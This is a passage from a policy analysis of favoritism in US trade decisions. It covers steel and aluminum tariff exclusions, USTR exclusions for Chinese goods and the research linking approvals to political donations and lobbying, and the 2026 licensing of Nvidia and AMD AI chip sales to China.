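Commerce complained that the auditors had used a small, dated sample and a survey they had not verified. The auditors based their findings on the case files, and the random cases alone gave much the same results as the full sample. They chose not to project the figures to all contested requests, because the cases varied so much. The audit is therefore better evidence of how officials worked than of how many importers they wrongly refused.

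### What Commerce changed

BIS accepted all the recommendations addressed to it, which were to require public summaries of confidential information, document the reasons for changing a decision memo, and protect the spreadsheets. ITA agreed to follow the eight-week requirement and document its reasoning. It designed a new memo with space for its analysis of quality, quantity and timing, and planned to attach the memo to the published decision.

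ITA refused two other recommendations. It would not consider plant capacity, arguing that figures for a whole plant are a poor guide to whether a firm can fill a particular order. It also would not create a way for its experts to obtain missing information. ITA said that letting experts question firms privately would threaten impartiality, and that a formal procedure would take too much time given the number of requests.

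ITA's refusal had some basis, because the 2019 alert had criticized Commerce for private contact. But if officials can't ask questions, they have no way to find out which of two contradictory forms is true. The inspector general replied that it had not proposed private conversations between experts and firms. Written questions, posted with the answers where both sides can see them, would seem to address both concerns, though they would mean more paperwork for staff.

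GAO's 2020 recommendations were mostly about efficiency, and they had some effect. GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2021) reports that BIS rejected 10 percent of requests for errors on the new site, down from 18 percent on the old one. Officials decided 83 percent of requests within their own time limits, up from 21 percent, but only 64 percent of contested requests. Commerce had not updated its public guidance since mid-2019, despite a major rule change in December 2020. Importers that relied on the official user guide would therefore have had outdated instructions, a problem that a trade lawyer could presumably have helped them avoid.

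### Did lobbying help the importers?

BIS published the requests, so researchers could compare them with political spending. Fotak and colleagues matched 14,671 steel and aluminum requests to listed companies and found that neither lobbying nor campaign contributions to either party predicted approval. The number of objections and the availability of a US substitute did predict the outcome, as the stated criteria would suggest.

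They ran this test as a check on their study of the tariffs on Chinese goods, which found that contributions did matter. They attribute the difference to the steel program's transparency and its oversight by an inspector general. Transparency is a plausible reason, but the oversight was weaker than they imply. Firms filed these requests while officials were holding meetings without notes, before BIS told its staff to record contacts.

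The result is still fairly strong evidence against favoritism toward applicants. BIS approved nearly 89 percent of the matched requests and refused about 1,600, enough refusals to reveal a large effect of contributions if there was one. But listed companies did better than applicants as a whole, so the result may not hold for private firms.

One study covered all 163,522 steel requests that 957 firms, most of them private, filed on the new site from June 2019 to January 2021. The more a firm spent on lobbying in the year of its request, the less likely BIS was to approve the request. This held after controlling for objections and the firm's size, age and industry. BIS was also less likely to approve larger requests.

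The researchers suggest that officials may have been wary of seeming to favor well-connected firms, or may have leaned toward protecting the steel industry. Both explanations are guesses, because the researchers could observe only the outcomes. The way they measured success may also explain part of the result. In their data BIS approved 61 percent of requests, while GAO's figures for a similar period imply an approval rate of about 75 percent for decided steel requests. The researchers may therefore have counted rejections for paperwork errors as refusals. Errors were common even among experienced importers, and GAO found that one steel company had 40 percent of its 5,542 requests rejected. If firms that lobby also file in bulk and make more mistakes, the result would be weak evidence about the role of politics.

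The same researchers found that BIS was more likely to approve imports from countries that voted with the United States at the United Nations, and from countries that had supplied the United States with more of its steel before the tariffs. BIS was allowed to consider national security, but GAO reports that as of August 2021 BIS had never decided a request on that ground. Officials may have considered foreign relations without recording it, or US allies may sell more of the specialized steel that US mills don't make. In either case, the advantage depended on the exporting country, and an importer could get it without political donations by switching to a supplier in a favored country.

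### Did the objectors have the influence?

Both studies measured the politics of the firms asking for exclusions, but neither measured the contributions or lobbying of the producers who opposed them. This gap matters because objections largely decided the contested steel cases, and ITA often accepted them without evidence. Objectors also privately requested the change in criteria and made the unofficial appeals described in the 2019 alert. If officials deferred more to politically connected producers, Fotak and colleagues would have missed it, because they counted objections without considering who filed them.

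Commerce also changed the rules in the objectors' favor. Domestic suppliers complained that the eight-week limit held them to a higher standard than foreign ones, and in December 2020 Commerce relaxed it. A US mill that needed 18 weeks to make and deliver a product could now block an exclusion for an import that would take 20. After complaints about inflated requests, Commerce also made importers certify that they needed the quantities they requested. The Mercatus Center says these complaints came from objectors with limited capacity, who lobbied successfully to curb the practice.

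Importers also gained the right to rebut objections in 2018, and the December 2020 rule exempted 123 product categories, so importers no longer had to apply for them. Commerce made these changes in published rules, which is a much better way to respond to lobbying than quietly altering a checklist after a message from one firm.

By then BIS's standard practice was to approve requests that drew no objections, so US producers could bargain over whether to object. According to the Mercatus Center, importers and producers used the process to negotiate purchase agreements. Commerce officials told GAO that some firms may have withdrawn requests after reaching a deal with an objector. A producer could offer to drop its objection in return for an order. Such a deal might suit both firms, but it would have little to do with whether the United States could supply the product.

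Objectors seem to have had more influence than applicants, mostly because the rules gave it to them. In GAO's data, BIS approved 18 percent of contested steel requests. The tariffs were meant to protect US producers, so officials who sided with them were to some extent doing their job. Testing for favoritism would therefore require comparing objectors with one another, to see whether producers with political connections lost less often than others with equally good evidence.

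### From exclusions to inclusions

In spring 2025, BIS (2025) announced a rule that ended the exclusion process, so importers that could not find a US supplier could no longer request exclusions. The rule also created a process for US manufacturers and trade associations to ask BIS to extend the tariffs to more "derivative" products, meaning goods made with steel or aluminum.

Producers could apply during three two-week windows a year, according to White & Case's *Commerce Department Opens New Steel and Aluminum Section 232 Tariff Inclusions Process*. The public then had two weeks to comment, and BIS was supposed to decide within 60 days of the start of the comment period.

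In the first round, BIS added 407 product categories and granted virtually every request for products that no other tariff measure or investigation covered (Bloomberg Law, *Steel Importers Battle Their Competitors for Tariff Relief*, 2025). No rebuttal succeeded. BIS refused only 60 tariff codes, typically because another Section 232 tariff applied to them (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Opens Inclusions Window for Section 232 Steel and Aluminum Tariffs*, 2025).

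Goldens' Foundry and Machine Company, a small manufacturer in Georgia, asked for the tariffs to cover kettlebells and dumbbells. It argued that imports affected national security by reducing demand for domestic steel. Peloton replied that this greatly overstated the risk from imported exercise equipment. There were similar disputes over chainsaws, washing machines and shaving cream cans. BIS sent the list of newly covered products to the Federal Register on a Friday, and importers had to start paying the following Monday.

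In 2019, an objection from a US producer usually defeated a steel importer's exclusion request. In 2025, importers objected to requests to add products to the tariffs, and their objections failed. Objections evidently carried weight in the earlier program because they came from the producers the tariff was meant to help. Near-automatic approval in 2025 left officials little room to favor one applicant over another. The risk of capture came from the standard itself, which was loose enough to let in almost any product. The benefit was also shared more widely than that of an exclusion, because a tariff on imported kettlebells helps every US company that makes them.

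The next round brought 95 requests, with comments due by October 21, 2025, according to Thompson Hine's *The Department of Commerce Posts Second Tranche of Items for Potential Inclusion* (2025). Finn's *BIS Steel & Aluminum Derivative Decision Pushed to 2026* (2025) reported that BIS was due to decide by November 28 but put the decisions off until 2026 without explanation. An importer waiting on such a decision is in much the position McChesney described in his account of rent extraction, because its product could become subject to a heavy tariff at almost any time and only officials know when. Nobody has shown that officials used the delay to ask for anything, but an unexplained delay gives them the opportunity.

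The metals tariffs have continued to spread. By July 2026, products made mainly of steel, aluminum or copper generally faced a 50 percent tariff, and derivative goods faced 25 percent. Commerce was planning a process for extending the copper tariffs to more products, according to *Commerce Department weighing more copper tariffs* (Hawkins, 2026).

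## How exclusions from the tariffs on Chinese goods were decided

While the Commerce Department was ruling on steel and aluminum, the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) was running a larger exclusion program for goods from China. USTR is a small agency that handles trade policy for the President. Political donors seem to have done better or worse in its program depending on which party they supported. Fotak and colleagues did not find this pattern for steel. Researchers disagree about whether officials were trading favors or learning from the firms that lobbied them.

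### The process and its criteria

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets USTR retaliate against foreign trade practices that it finds "unreasonable or discriminatory." In March 2018 it made that finding about China's policies on technology transfer and intellectual property. It then put tariffs on four successive lists of Chinese goods, eventually 25 percent on the first three and 7.5 percent on the fourth.

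Importers and trade associations could ask USTR to exclude a product. According to Fotak and colleagues, USTR said it would be more likely to agree if the tariff would seriously harm American interests, if no substitute was available outside China, and if the product was not strategically important to China. To judge strategic importance, it looked to "Made in China 2025," the Chinese government's plan to lead in high-tech manufacturing. Officials told GAO that no single factor was essential, and GAO reports that USTR might, for example, grant a request that showed severe harm even if the product was available outside China. Because the criteria had no fixed weights, officials had a great deal of discretion.

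USTR posted each request for public comment. Its lawyers judged the merits, later with help from contractors and staff on loan from other agencies. Other agencies checked whether customs officers could tell the product apart from similar goods. USTR then published its decision, with no appeal. According to *The Informational Value of Lobbying in the Tariff Exclusion Process* (Yan, 2025), reviewers relied heavily on what applicants told them, and requests on the third list took 143 days on average.

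An exclusion covered a product, so every importer of that product could use it, including firms that had not applied. It reached back to the date of the tariff and lasted a year unless USTR renewed it. USTR let 75 percent of the exclusions lapse. Yan's counts show how much harder it became to get one:

| Tariff list | Requests | Approved | Approved, among firms that lobbied on these tariffs |
|---|---|---|---|
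| 1 | 10,813 | 32.8% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 2,869 | 37.4% | 62.8% |
| 3 | 30,283 | 4.9% | 14.1% |
| 4 | 8,780 | 6.6% | 10.3% |
| All | 52,745 | 12.9% | 22.4% |

The main reason USTR gave for denying requests was that applicants had not shown severe economic harm. USTR never fully documented its procedures, including how reviewers should judge harm. GAO's *U.S.-China Trade* (2021) criticized this and found that reviewers handled multiple requests from the same company inconsistently. One case file did not explain the final decision.

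### Contributions and approvals

Fotak and colleagues matched the requests to publicly traded companies and had complete data for 7,015 requests. USTR approved 1,022 of these, or 14.6 percent. The researchers then totaled each company's political action committee contributions to each party and its lobbying spending in the 2016 election cycle, scaling both by the company's assets. They chose that cycle because it ended before the tariffs existed, so no firm could have been giving to win an exclusion.

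Firms behind the approved requests had given Republicans an average of $3.80 per million dollars of assets, compared with $1.70 for firms behind the rejected requests. They had given Democrats less than the rejected group had, $0.31 compared with $0.57. These differences could reflect the firms' industries or the tariff lists their products were on, so the researchers used a probit model, which estimates how each factor changes the probability of approval when the others are held fixed. The model includes the tariff list, broad product group and industry, the firm's size, profitability and investment, and rough measures of the three criteria.

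A firm that gave one standard deviation more to Republicans was 3.94 percentage points more likely to win approval. Giving one standard deviation more to Democrats lowered the chance by 3.40 points, and spending one standard deviation more on lobbying raised it by 2.15 points. For comparison, having a substitute available outside China lowered the chance by 3.3 points. For a firm with $7.3 billion in assets, about typical for the sample, one standard deviation was only about $44,000 in giving to Republicans, $13,000 in giving to Democrats and $75,000 in lobbying.

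Fotak and colleagues estimate that political spending produced a net 94 additional approvals. Their averages imply that contributions account for only about 20 of these, because giving to Republicans gained firms some 93 approvals while giving to Democrats lost them some 72. Lobbying accounts for the other 74. The net figure therefore leaves out most of the apparent favoritism, which moved exclusions from firms that gave to Democrats to firms that gave to Republicans.

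### How well the result holds up

The link with contributions held under most of the changes the researchers made to their model. They left out firms from Republican states, in case officials were protecting places that China's own tariffs had targeted. They also left out the industries that give most to Republicans, compared firms within the same state, and controlled for employment and exposure to political risk. The pattern was the same among donors alone, so the result is not simply a difference between politically active firms and the rest.

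An especially telling test covers 1,836 requests in which different firms applied under the same ten-digit tariff code and got different answers. Even among these, Republican donors did better and Democratic donors did worse, although the Republican effect was only marginally significant. The effect of lobbying was less robust, losing statistical significance when the researchers compared firms within the same state.

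Other tests give less support to the idea of a spoils system. The results do not support the researchers' claim that gifts to more influential politicians always had a larger effect. Gifts to Republicans on the Senate Finance Committee had no statistically significant effect, and neither did gifts to Democrats in the Senate leadership. Firms that gave to President Trump's inaugural committee did no better than others, which is surprising if officials were repaying the President's supporters. Firms that hired lobbyists who worked for the administration before or afterward did better.

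The evidence on contributions also comes from roughly 120 donors, because a firm's contributions are the same for all its requests. The average firm filed 19.44 requests, so the 7,015 requests came from about 360 firms, and only about a third of those had a political action committee.

The model's biggest weakness is how it measures the stated criteria. USTR rejected most requests for failing to show severe harm, but the model's only measure of harm is whether the product was a finished good or a part. If Republican donors tended to be manufacturers with a lot to lose from the tariffs, the model would mostly fail to account for this.

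The results for strategic importance are also inconsistent. Fotak and colleagues estimate that being on a newspaper's list of Made in China 2025 products cut the chance of approval by 67 percentage points, and they say USTR almost never approved requests for these products. But the products made up 62 percent of approved requests and 35 percent of rejected ones. In the researchers' simpler linear model, the effect is about 12 points. The estimates for contributions are nearly the same with or without the three criteria, so this problem probably did not create them, but it undermines the claim that strategic importance was the strongest influence on decisions.

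### What an approval was worth

The study estimated the value of an exclusion from share prices. Over the five days around an approval, the applicant's shares rose 0.51 percent more than market movements would predict. For the median firm, worth about $10 billion, that is a gain of $51 million. Winning all 19.44 requests would be worth about $991 million, and an extra 3.94 percent chance of that is worth $39 million. By the same arithmetic, giving one standard deviation more to Democrats cost a firm about $34 million. If these figures are right, a $44,000 contribution came with an expected gain nearly 900 times as large.

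These estimated gains are almost certainly too high. At $51 million each, the 1,022 approvals would have added $52 billion to share values (Fotak and colleagues say $57 billion). According to *Exclusions for Sale*, a Paris School of Economics brief on research by Davin Chor, Matthew Grant and Bingjing Li, the whole program exempted $53 billion of imports, or 15.8 percent of the trade that the tariffs targeted. Even at 25 percent, the tariff on that much trade is about $13 billion a year. The listed firms held only about 15 percent of the approvals, and most exclusions lapsed, so investors had little reason to value them at four times the program's total yearly savings. The method may have counted some gains several times, since a firm that won five exclusions on one day had only one share-price movement that day.

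Fotak and colleagues also argue that investors expected the favoritism and had already priced in approvals for Republican donors. On an approval, shares rose 2.18 percent at donor firms that leaned less toward Republicans and fell 0.81 percent at those that leaned more toward them.

But a difference of a few points in the odds cannot explain such a gap. If an exclusion is worth the same to two firms, and investors give one a 12 percent chance of approval and the other a 20 percent chance, approval should produce similar gains, raising the first firm's market value by 88 percent of the exclusion's worth and the second's by 80 percent. The comparison rests on 254 approvals, and the equivalent test on rejected requests was inconclusive.

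### Lobbying as a sign of harm

Lobbying looks more important and less partisan in *Trade lobbying works (for big firms)* (Eldes, Lee and Osgood, 2025), which covers all 52,746 requests, most of them from private firms. The study used lobbying reports from 2018 to 2020 to identify applicants that had lobbied specifically on the China tariffs. Those firms were 10 to 16 percentage points more likely to win an exclusion than similar firms that had not, which roughly doubled their chances.

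Among producers of goods, lobbying raised the chance of approval by 40 percentage points for large firms and 45 for very large ones, but by only about 4 for small firms, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Lobbying did essentially nothing for firms that owned subsidiaries in China, even though nearly all of them were very large.

Eldes and colleagues interpret lobbying as a costly signal. USTR wanted to keep most of the tariffs while avoiding the worst damage to the economy, and it could not easily tell which of more than 4,500 applicants were exaggerating the harm to them. A firm that spent money and time on lobbying showed that the tariff was hurting it. On this view, officials then favored large firms because they employ more Americans, and passed over firms with Chinese subsidiaries because more of the benefit would go to China.

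The signal theory does not easily explain the size effect. A $50,000 lobbying bill is a much bigger sacrifice for a small firm than for a large one, so it should be a stronger signal of how badly the small firm was hurt. Eldes and colleagues acknowledge this tension. Officials would favor large firms whether they cared about jobs or about what a firm could do for them politically.

They doubt that firms were trading support for exclusions, since only about 13 percent of the applicants' lobbying reports on these tariffs concerned contacts with USTR or the offices of the President and Vice President, while 54 percent concerned Congress. But Fotak and colleagues list press reports of legislators from both parties intervening for particular firms, including Republican Senator Lindsey Graham for Electrolux and Democratic Senator Sheldon Whitehouse for BedJet, which makes bed climate systems. A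 senator who presses a donor's case may be returning a favor, helping a local employer, or both.

Eldes and colleagues also tested whether lobbying worked better for firms that gave more to Republicans, and found that it did not. This does not necessarily contradict the results on contributions, because a firm's contributions could raise its chances without making its lobbying more effective. The two studies also used different samples, one of all applicants and the other of only listed firms.

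The evidence on geography is mixed too. Eldes and colleagues found that firms in states that voted for Trump did slightly worse and that firms in swing states got no special treatment. Lopatin, Mendoza and Westenberg found in *Section 301 and politics* that the probability of approval was 10 percent higher in counties where the Republican vote share was 10 points higher. Neither pattern establishes officials' motives, because Republican counties may also have more of the factories that depend on Chinese parts.

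### Did lobbying improve the targeting of relief?

Yan estimates a smaller effect of lobbying, about 5 percentage points, after grouping subsidiaries under their parent companies and accounting for how much of each product came from China. Of the 203 corporate groups that lobbied, 89 received no exclusions. Before any adjustment, firms that lobbied did no better than applicants as a whole on the first tariff list, which produced more than half of all approvals. Eldes and colleagues, however, find that lobbying helped on that list too. The two studies identify lobbying firms differently, which may explain the conflict.

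Officials seem to have considered economic need. Yan found that approval was more likely when buyers could not easily switch suppliers. Yan also reports that Chor, Grant and Li found that approvals tracked reliance on Chinese suppliers. Swenson (2025), in *The Effects of U.S. Trade War Tariff Exemptions on U.S. Trade*, concludes from detailed trade data that approvals were consistent with the stated limits on exempting products available elsewhere. These findings show that the criteria mattered, but they do not rule out favoritism, because officials could have applied the criteria to most requests and bent them for a few.

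Yan's main contribution is a model of how lobbying might inform officials. In the model, the government sets a tariff, knowing that firms will ask for exclusions. Each firm knows how much its exclusion would advance the government's goals, and can pay a fixed cost to lobby, which gives officials an imperfect signal of this. Officials approve the request if their estimate of the benefit, plus a random political element, is above zero. Only firms with good cases find lobbying worth the cost, so officials learn something from which firms lobby.

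When Yan fits the model to the data, lobbying reduces the economic loss from the tariffs from $2.59 billion to $2.12 billion, or about 18 percent. Better targeting accounts for only about $50 million of this $470 million gain, because the loss rises only to $2.17 billion if lobbying stops after the government has set the tariff. The rest comes from the government choosing a lower tariff, 20.7 percent on average instead of 24.3 percent, because it expects firms to lobby.

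Yan explains the lower tariff by arguing that the government wants to spare firms the cost of lobbying. This is hard to accept, because that cost totals only about $37 million and is not part of the objective Yan gives the government. The model also predicts that 3 percent of requests from firms that did not lobby would succeed, but about 9 percent did. It therefore probably overstates how much officials needed lobbying to find good cases.

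Chor, Grant and Li studied the exclusion process as a whole and did not model lobbying. As Yan describes their analysis, exclusions act as a safety valve that lets the government set higher tariffs than it otherwise would. Any exemption process may similarly make a government more willing to impose a harsh rule, because it can relieve the worst cases.

Yan's model cannot show whether firms bought favors, because it assumes that lobbying only conveys information and treats the government's political preferences as set before any firm lobbies.

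### Information or favors?

The information theory explains why lobbying helped, why approvals followed economic need, and why many firms lobbied and got nothing. It does not explain why giving to Democrats in 2016 should hurt a firm in 2019, since a firm's donations don't affect how easily its imports can be replaced. Fotak and colleagues conclude that officials rewarded supporters and punished opponents, which would be a quid pro quo.

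At least two other explanations are possible. One is that officials may have been quicker to return calls from firms they knew through Republican politics. Democratic donors would then have lost out even if nobody meant to punish them. This would still be unfair, but a rule about contacts could prevent it more easily than it could prevent deliberate retaliation.

Ownership of Chinese subsidiaries could also explain some of the apparent political bias. Eldes and colleagues found that it greatly reduced a firm's chances of getting an exclusion, and Fotak and colleagues did not control for it. If companies with plants in China gave relatively more to Democrats, officials' dislike of offshoring would look like political punishment in the data. Nobody has tested this, though it would only require adding one variable to Fotak and colleagues' model.

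The favors theory has its own gaps, since it does not explain why inaugural donors got no advantage, or why firms with Chinese subsidiaries gained so little from lobbying despite their size and money. Individual cases do not settle whether the theory is right. Fotak and colleagues cite Meco, a Tennessee grill maker that spent $40,000 lobbying USTR and won several exclusions for parts covered by Made in China 2025. Granting these exclusions departed from one of USTR's stated criteria, but USTR treated no criterion as decisive, and Meco may have shown severe harm.

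The results on contributions are the strongest statistical sign of favoritism in either tariff program. They do not prove it, because the model barely measures harm, the criterion that decided most requests. These studies cite no document or witness showing that an official granted an exclusion in return for support.

### Why steel looked different

The same administration ran the exclusion programs for Chinese goods and for steel in the same years. Fotak and colleagues attribute the weaker evidence of favoritism in the steel program to its transparency and its inspector general. But USTR, which handled exclusions for Chinese goods, also published its requests, comments and decisions, and Commerce, which handled steel, also kept poor records. The two programs therefore differed less in openness than this explanation requires.

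A simpler possibility is that the steel test could not have detected the effect. In the steel sample, the estimated effects of giving to each party have the same signs as in the China sample and are slightly larger per dollar, but they are so imprecise that the true effects could easily be zero. The steel applicants also gave far less, and their contributions to Republicans varied by only about $0.30 per million dollars of assets, compared with about $6 for the China applicants. If contributions had the same effect per dollar as they seem to have had at USTR, a typical difference in giving to Republicans among steel applicants would have changed the chance of approval by only about 0.2 percentage points. That is too small for the test to detect, though it could have detected a much stronger bias.

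The difference in approval rates may also matter. Commerce approved about 89 percent of the steel requests in the sample, so most firms did not need a favor. USTR approved 14.6 percent, so its officials had more worthy applicants than they were willing to accept. Approval rates are not a full explanation, though, because Commerce could have punished Democratic donors by refusing their requests.

Objections probably explain more. In the steel program, requests usually failed if a single US producer objected and succeeded if none did, so there were few close cases for politics to affect. Third parties could also comment on the China requests, but Eldes and colleagues found that opposition reduced the chance of approval on only two of the four lists, while endorsements helped fairly consistently. USTR decided mainly on its own view of how much harm a tariff would do. An applicant's lobbyist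 has much more room to argue about harm than about whether a US mill has offered to make the product.

The scope of the exclusions doesn't help explain the contrast with steel. An exclusion from the China tariffs applied to every importer of the product, whereas a steel exclusion applied only to the firm that requested it. Sharing the benefit with competitors should have made an exclusion less valuable to the applicant, so one would expect less favoritism at USTR, unless applicants could describe products so narrowly that nobody else imported them. The choice of sample cannot explain the contrast either, because both samples consist of listed firms.

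The China and steel programs differ more in lobbying than in contributions. Lobbying was associated with more approvals in all three studies of the China program, but with fewer in the study of 957 firms that applied for steel exclusions. Errors in bulk filings may account for part of the steel result. The rest is consistent with the different decisions officials faced, since Commerce usually had a producer's objection to consider, while USTR had to estimate harm from the applicant's own account.

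## How licenses to sell AI chips to China were decided

The licenses to sell AI chips to China mostly concern two applicants, Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD, and the main decisions went up to President Trump. Researchers could look for favoritism in tariff exclusions by comparing successful and unsuccessful applicants, because hundreds of firms applied, but statistics are little help with only two. The evidence on chip licenses consists of license records that a House committee published in November 2026, sworn testimony from Nvidia executives, and a good deal of reporting that relies on unnamed officials.

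### The H20 ban and its reversal

After the United States restricted AI chip sales to China in 2022, Nvidia and AMD designed weaker chips, such as Nvidia's H20, to stay within the limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped H20 sales by requiring a license. In July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced during a trip to China that Washington would let sales resume.

BIS had still issued no H20 licenses when Reuters reported that thousands of applications from US firms had stalled, according to The Standard's *Uncertainty around Nvidia chip exports to Beijing*. Reuters' sources described a nearly paralyzed bureau that had delayed new rules, cut communication with industry, and lost staff through buyouts and resignations. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) put the backlog at tens of thousands of applications. BIS would need most of a year to process that many,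 so the figure may be too high. Current and former officials told the magazine that export controls had become a lower priority than trade negotiations.

The government licensed H20 sales to China after Nvidia and AMD agreed in August to give it 15 percent of the revenue. This resembles the rent extraction that McChesney described, because the government took away an existing business and gave it back for a payment. But the money was meant for the government, not for anyone's campaign.

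The stalled queue also created an opportunity for favoritism, even if nobody at BIS meant to favor anyone. When a licensing office stops working, most exporters can only wait, but a company whose chief executive can reach the President has a way around the queue.

### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could ship a stronger chip, the H200, to "approved customers in China" if the government received 25 percent of the sales. The H200 dates from 2023 and is a generation behind Nvidia's main Blackwell chips. A year after Trump's announcement, Huang told House lawmakers under oath that Trump had negotiated the terms himself, according to Cameron (2026), *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*.

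Within days, senators objected in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, noting that Trump's decision came hours after the Justice Department announced a crackdown on a network smuggling the same chips into China (Senate Banking Committee, 2025).

BIS put the decision into effect with a rule on January 13, 2026. The rule moved the H200, AMD's comparable MI325X and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if they stayed under set performance limits. More advanced chips such as Blackwell remained barred.

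To qualify, an applicant had to certify that the chip was on sale in the United States, that US customers could get enough of it, and that making more for China would not take factory capacity from chips for Americans. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what the company had shipped to US customers. The applicant also had to certify that the buyer screened its own customers and would not use the chips for military purposes. An independent US laboratory had to test the chips before export.

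Several of these conditions protect American buyers from a shortage and have little to do with how China uses the chips. BIS can check them fairly easily against Nvidia's sales records. The conditions most relevant to security are harder to check because they depend on how a company in China behaves, and BIS has to rely largely on what the seller and buyer say.

Case-by-case review was hardly neutral, because the President had already announced that sales would go ahead and the government stood to collect a quarter of the proceeds. It would have been hard for officials to refuse every application, but they could still decide which Chinese companies could buy chips, how many each could have, and on what conditions.

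### Approvals without deliveries

Licenses did not quickly lead to sales. In February 2026 David Peters, who heads export enforcement at the Commerce Department, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

In March the Justice Department charged three men tied to Super Micro Computer, a server maker that buys Nvidia's chips, with smuggling. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, then asked Lutnick to investigate whether Huang's remarks about smuggling had misled officials and influenced their decision to grant licenses. A letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website argued that if Nvidia could not keep track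 of chips bound for Southeast Asia, it was "extremely implausible" that it could meet the requirements for chips sent directly to China. If officials relied on a false assurance, that would be regulatory capture through the information a company supplied, rather than favoritism.

By mid-May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, to buy up to 75,000 H200s under each license. None of the chips had arrived, because Beijing had told its technology companies to wait, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. In July Reuters reported more approvals. According to Forkast, ZTE Kangxun Telecom and the server maker Maginfra were approved to buy Nvidia's chips, and a subsidiary of the software company Kingsoft was approved to buy AMD's. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, told Congress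 that month that "very few" H200s had shipped, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*.

Sales then rose for a while. In November Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from the H200 and related chips in China. If each chip sold for about $30,000, which is a guess, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number BIS had approved for both companies. H200s soon piled up in Hong Kong while Beijing held back import approvals, and Nvidia said it had stopped selling them to China.

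Beijing was reluctant to let the chips in, so the licenses were worth much less than the number of approved chips suggests. This reluctance tells us little about how BIS made its decisions, since officials approved the sales without knowing how many chips Beijing would let in.

### What the House committee published

On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to publish license information that ECRA normally keeps secret. The committee's press release, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), says that the companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact number and the figures for four large buyers:

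| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of all approved chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All other buyers | 607,868 | 69.1% |
| Total | 879,868 | 100% |

All four named buyers are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of companies it considers tied to the Chinese military. Together they account for 31 percent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that such companies received over 30 percent of the chips sent to China, and said this raised doubts about whether Commerce had conducted a serious security review. However, as of May 11 the records listed the chips as "approved, not shipped."

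Being on the Defense Department's list of companies linked to the Chinese military does not by itself stop a company from buying American chips, and some buyers were added to the list only after BIS had approved their licenses. Still, the January rule required assurances against military use, so it would be useful to know what the Defense Department recommended when BIS approved sales to listed companies. The published totals do not show this.

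The committee also said that Nvidia's applications relied on possible smuggling fronts. Its chairman, Brian Mast, named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, and called both "fake." The New York Times had reported that they had empty offices and connections to companies under national security sanctions. Neither company replied to CNBC's requests for comment. Mast left open whether the sales had been approved, saying "if BIS approved the sale of these chips to these firms." The Reuters report from July suggests that BIS did approve the sale to Maginfra, but it is unclear whether it approved any sale involving New Matrix.

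According to the committee, every application from Nvidia and AMD listed the risk of diversion as "low." Diversion, the main danger in these sales, means delivery to a user or for a use that the license did not allow. If the applicants supplied the rating, as the committee's wording suggests, it is not evidence that officials ignored a warning. But a rating that is always the same does not help a reviewer tell a safe buyer from a risky one. It is also hard to believe that a well-known company like Tencent and a little-known server company posed the same risk.

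### Was one chip in four a strict standard?

BIS and the two companies have a reasonable defense, and the published figures support part of it. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, said the bureau seemed to have approved about one chip in four (the exact share is 26 percent) and was not approving everything "willy nilly." An Nvidia spokesman said the review had taken more than half a year and the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. BIS said several agencies take part in decisions and that it had given Congress information on denials as well as approvals.

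The 26 percent figure is weaker evidence of strictness than it looks, because it counts chips rather than applications, and a company that expects officials to cut its request has a reason to ask for too much. Steel importers faced similar complaints about inflated quantities. The January rule's volume limit would also have ruled out most of the request. To send 3.4 million chips to China, Nvidia and AMD would have had to ship 6.8 million of the same models to US customers. The approved number required US shipments of about 1.76 million. BIS could therefore have turned down a large part of the request without examining any buyers.

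The length of the review is hard to interpret too. The approvals recorded by May 11 came within four months of the January rule, so Nvidia's half a year must include either applications from before the rule or the later rounds. Four months is over the 90-day limit, but more than half of the exporters in CSIS's survey reported average waits above 180 days. These figures don't clearly show that Nvidia got its licenses faster than other exporters, and a company that had paid for priority might have expected a shorter wait.

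The policy also covered AMD, which agreed to the same payment as Nvidia on its 2025 sales, got the same case-by-case review for its comparable chip, and received approvals. If officials had wanted to reward Nvidia in particular, they could have given it an exclusive license, which would have been worth more.

### Nvidia's lobbying

CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (December 1, 2026) describes an aggressive campaign led by Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter. Sources told CBS that Teter spoke with government officials, including Lutnick, several times a day.

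Nvidia's $10 million in lobbying spending was about 0.4 percent of one quarter's revenue from the H200 and related chips in China. Tullock's model would predict far more, so this is another example of the puzzle of low spending. The amount alone cannot show whether the money made no difference or bought influence cheaply.

The contacts may matter more than the money, though speaking to officials several times a day is legal, and much of it may have been ordinary negotiation over license terms. When House lawmakers questioned Teter under oath on December 2, he discussed Nvidia's efforts to negotiate export conditions with federal officials, Gooding reports in *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*. Mast and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the interview also raised questions about Nvidia helping Chinese companies such as Alibaba negotiate the security conditions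 for H200s.

Those conditions exist to control what the Chinese buyer does with the chips. If the chairmen are right, the American seller was helping the buyer negotiate them with the US government. Only officials could push back, because secrecy kept others from objecting the way US mills could in the steel program.

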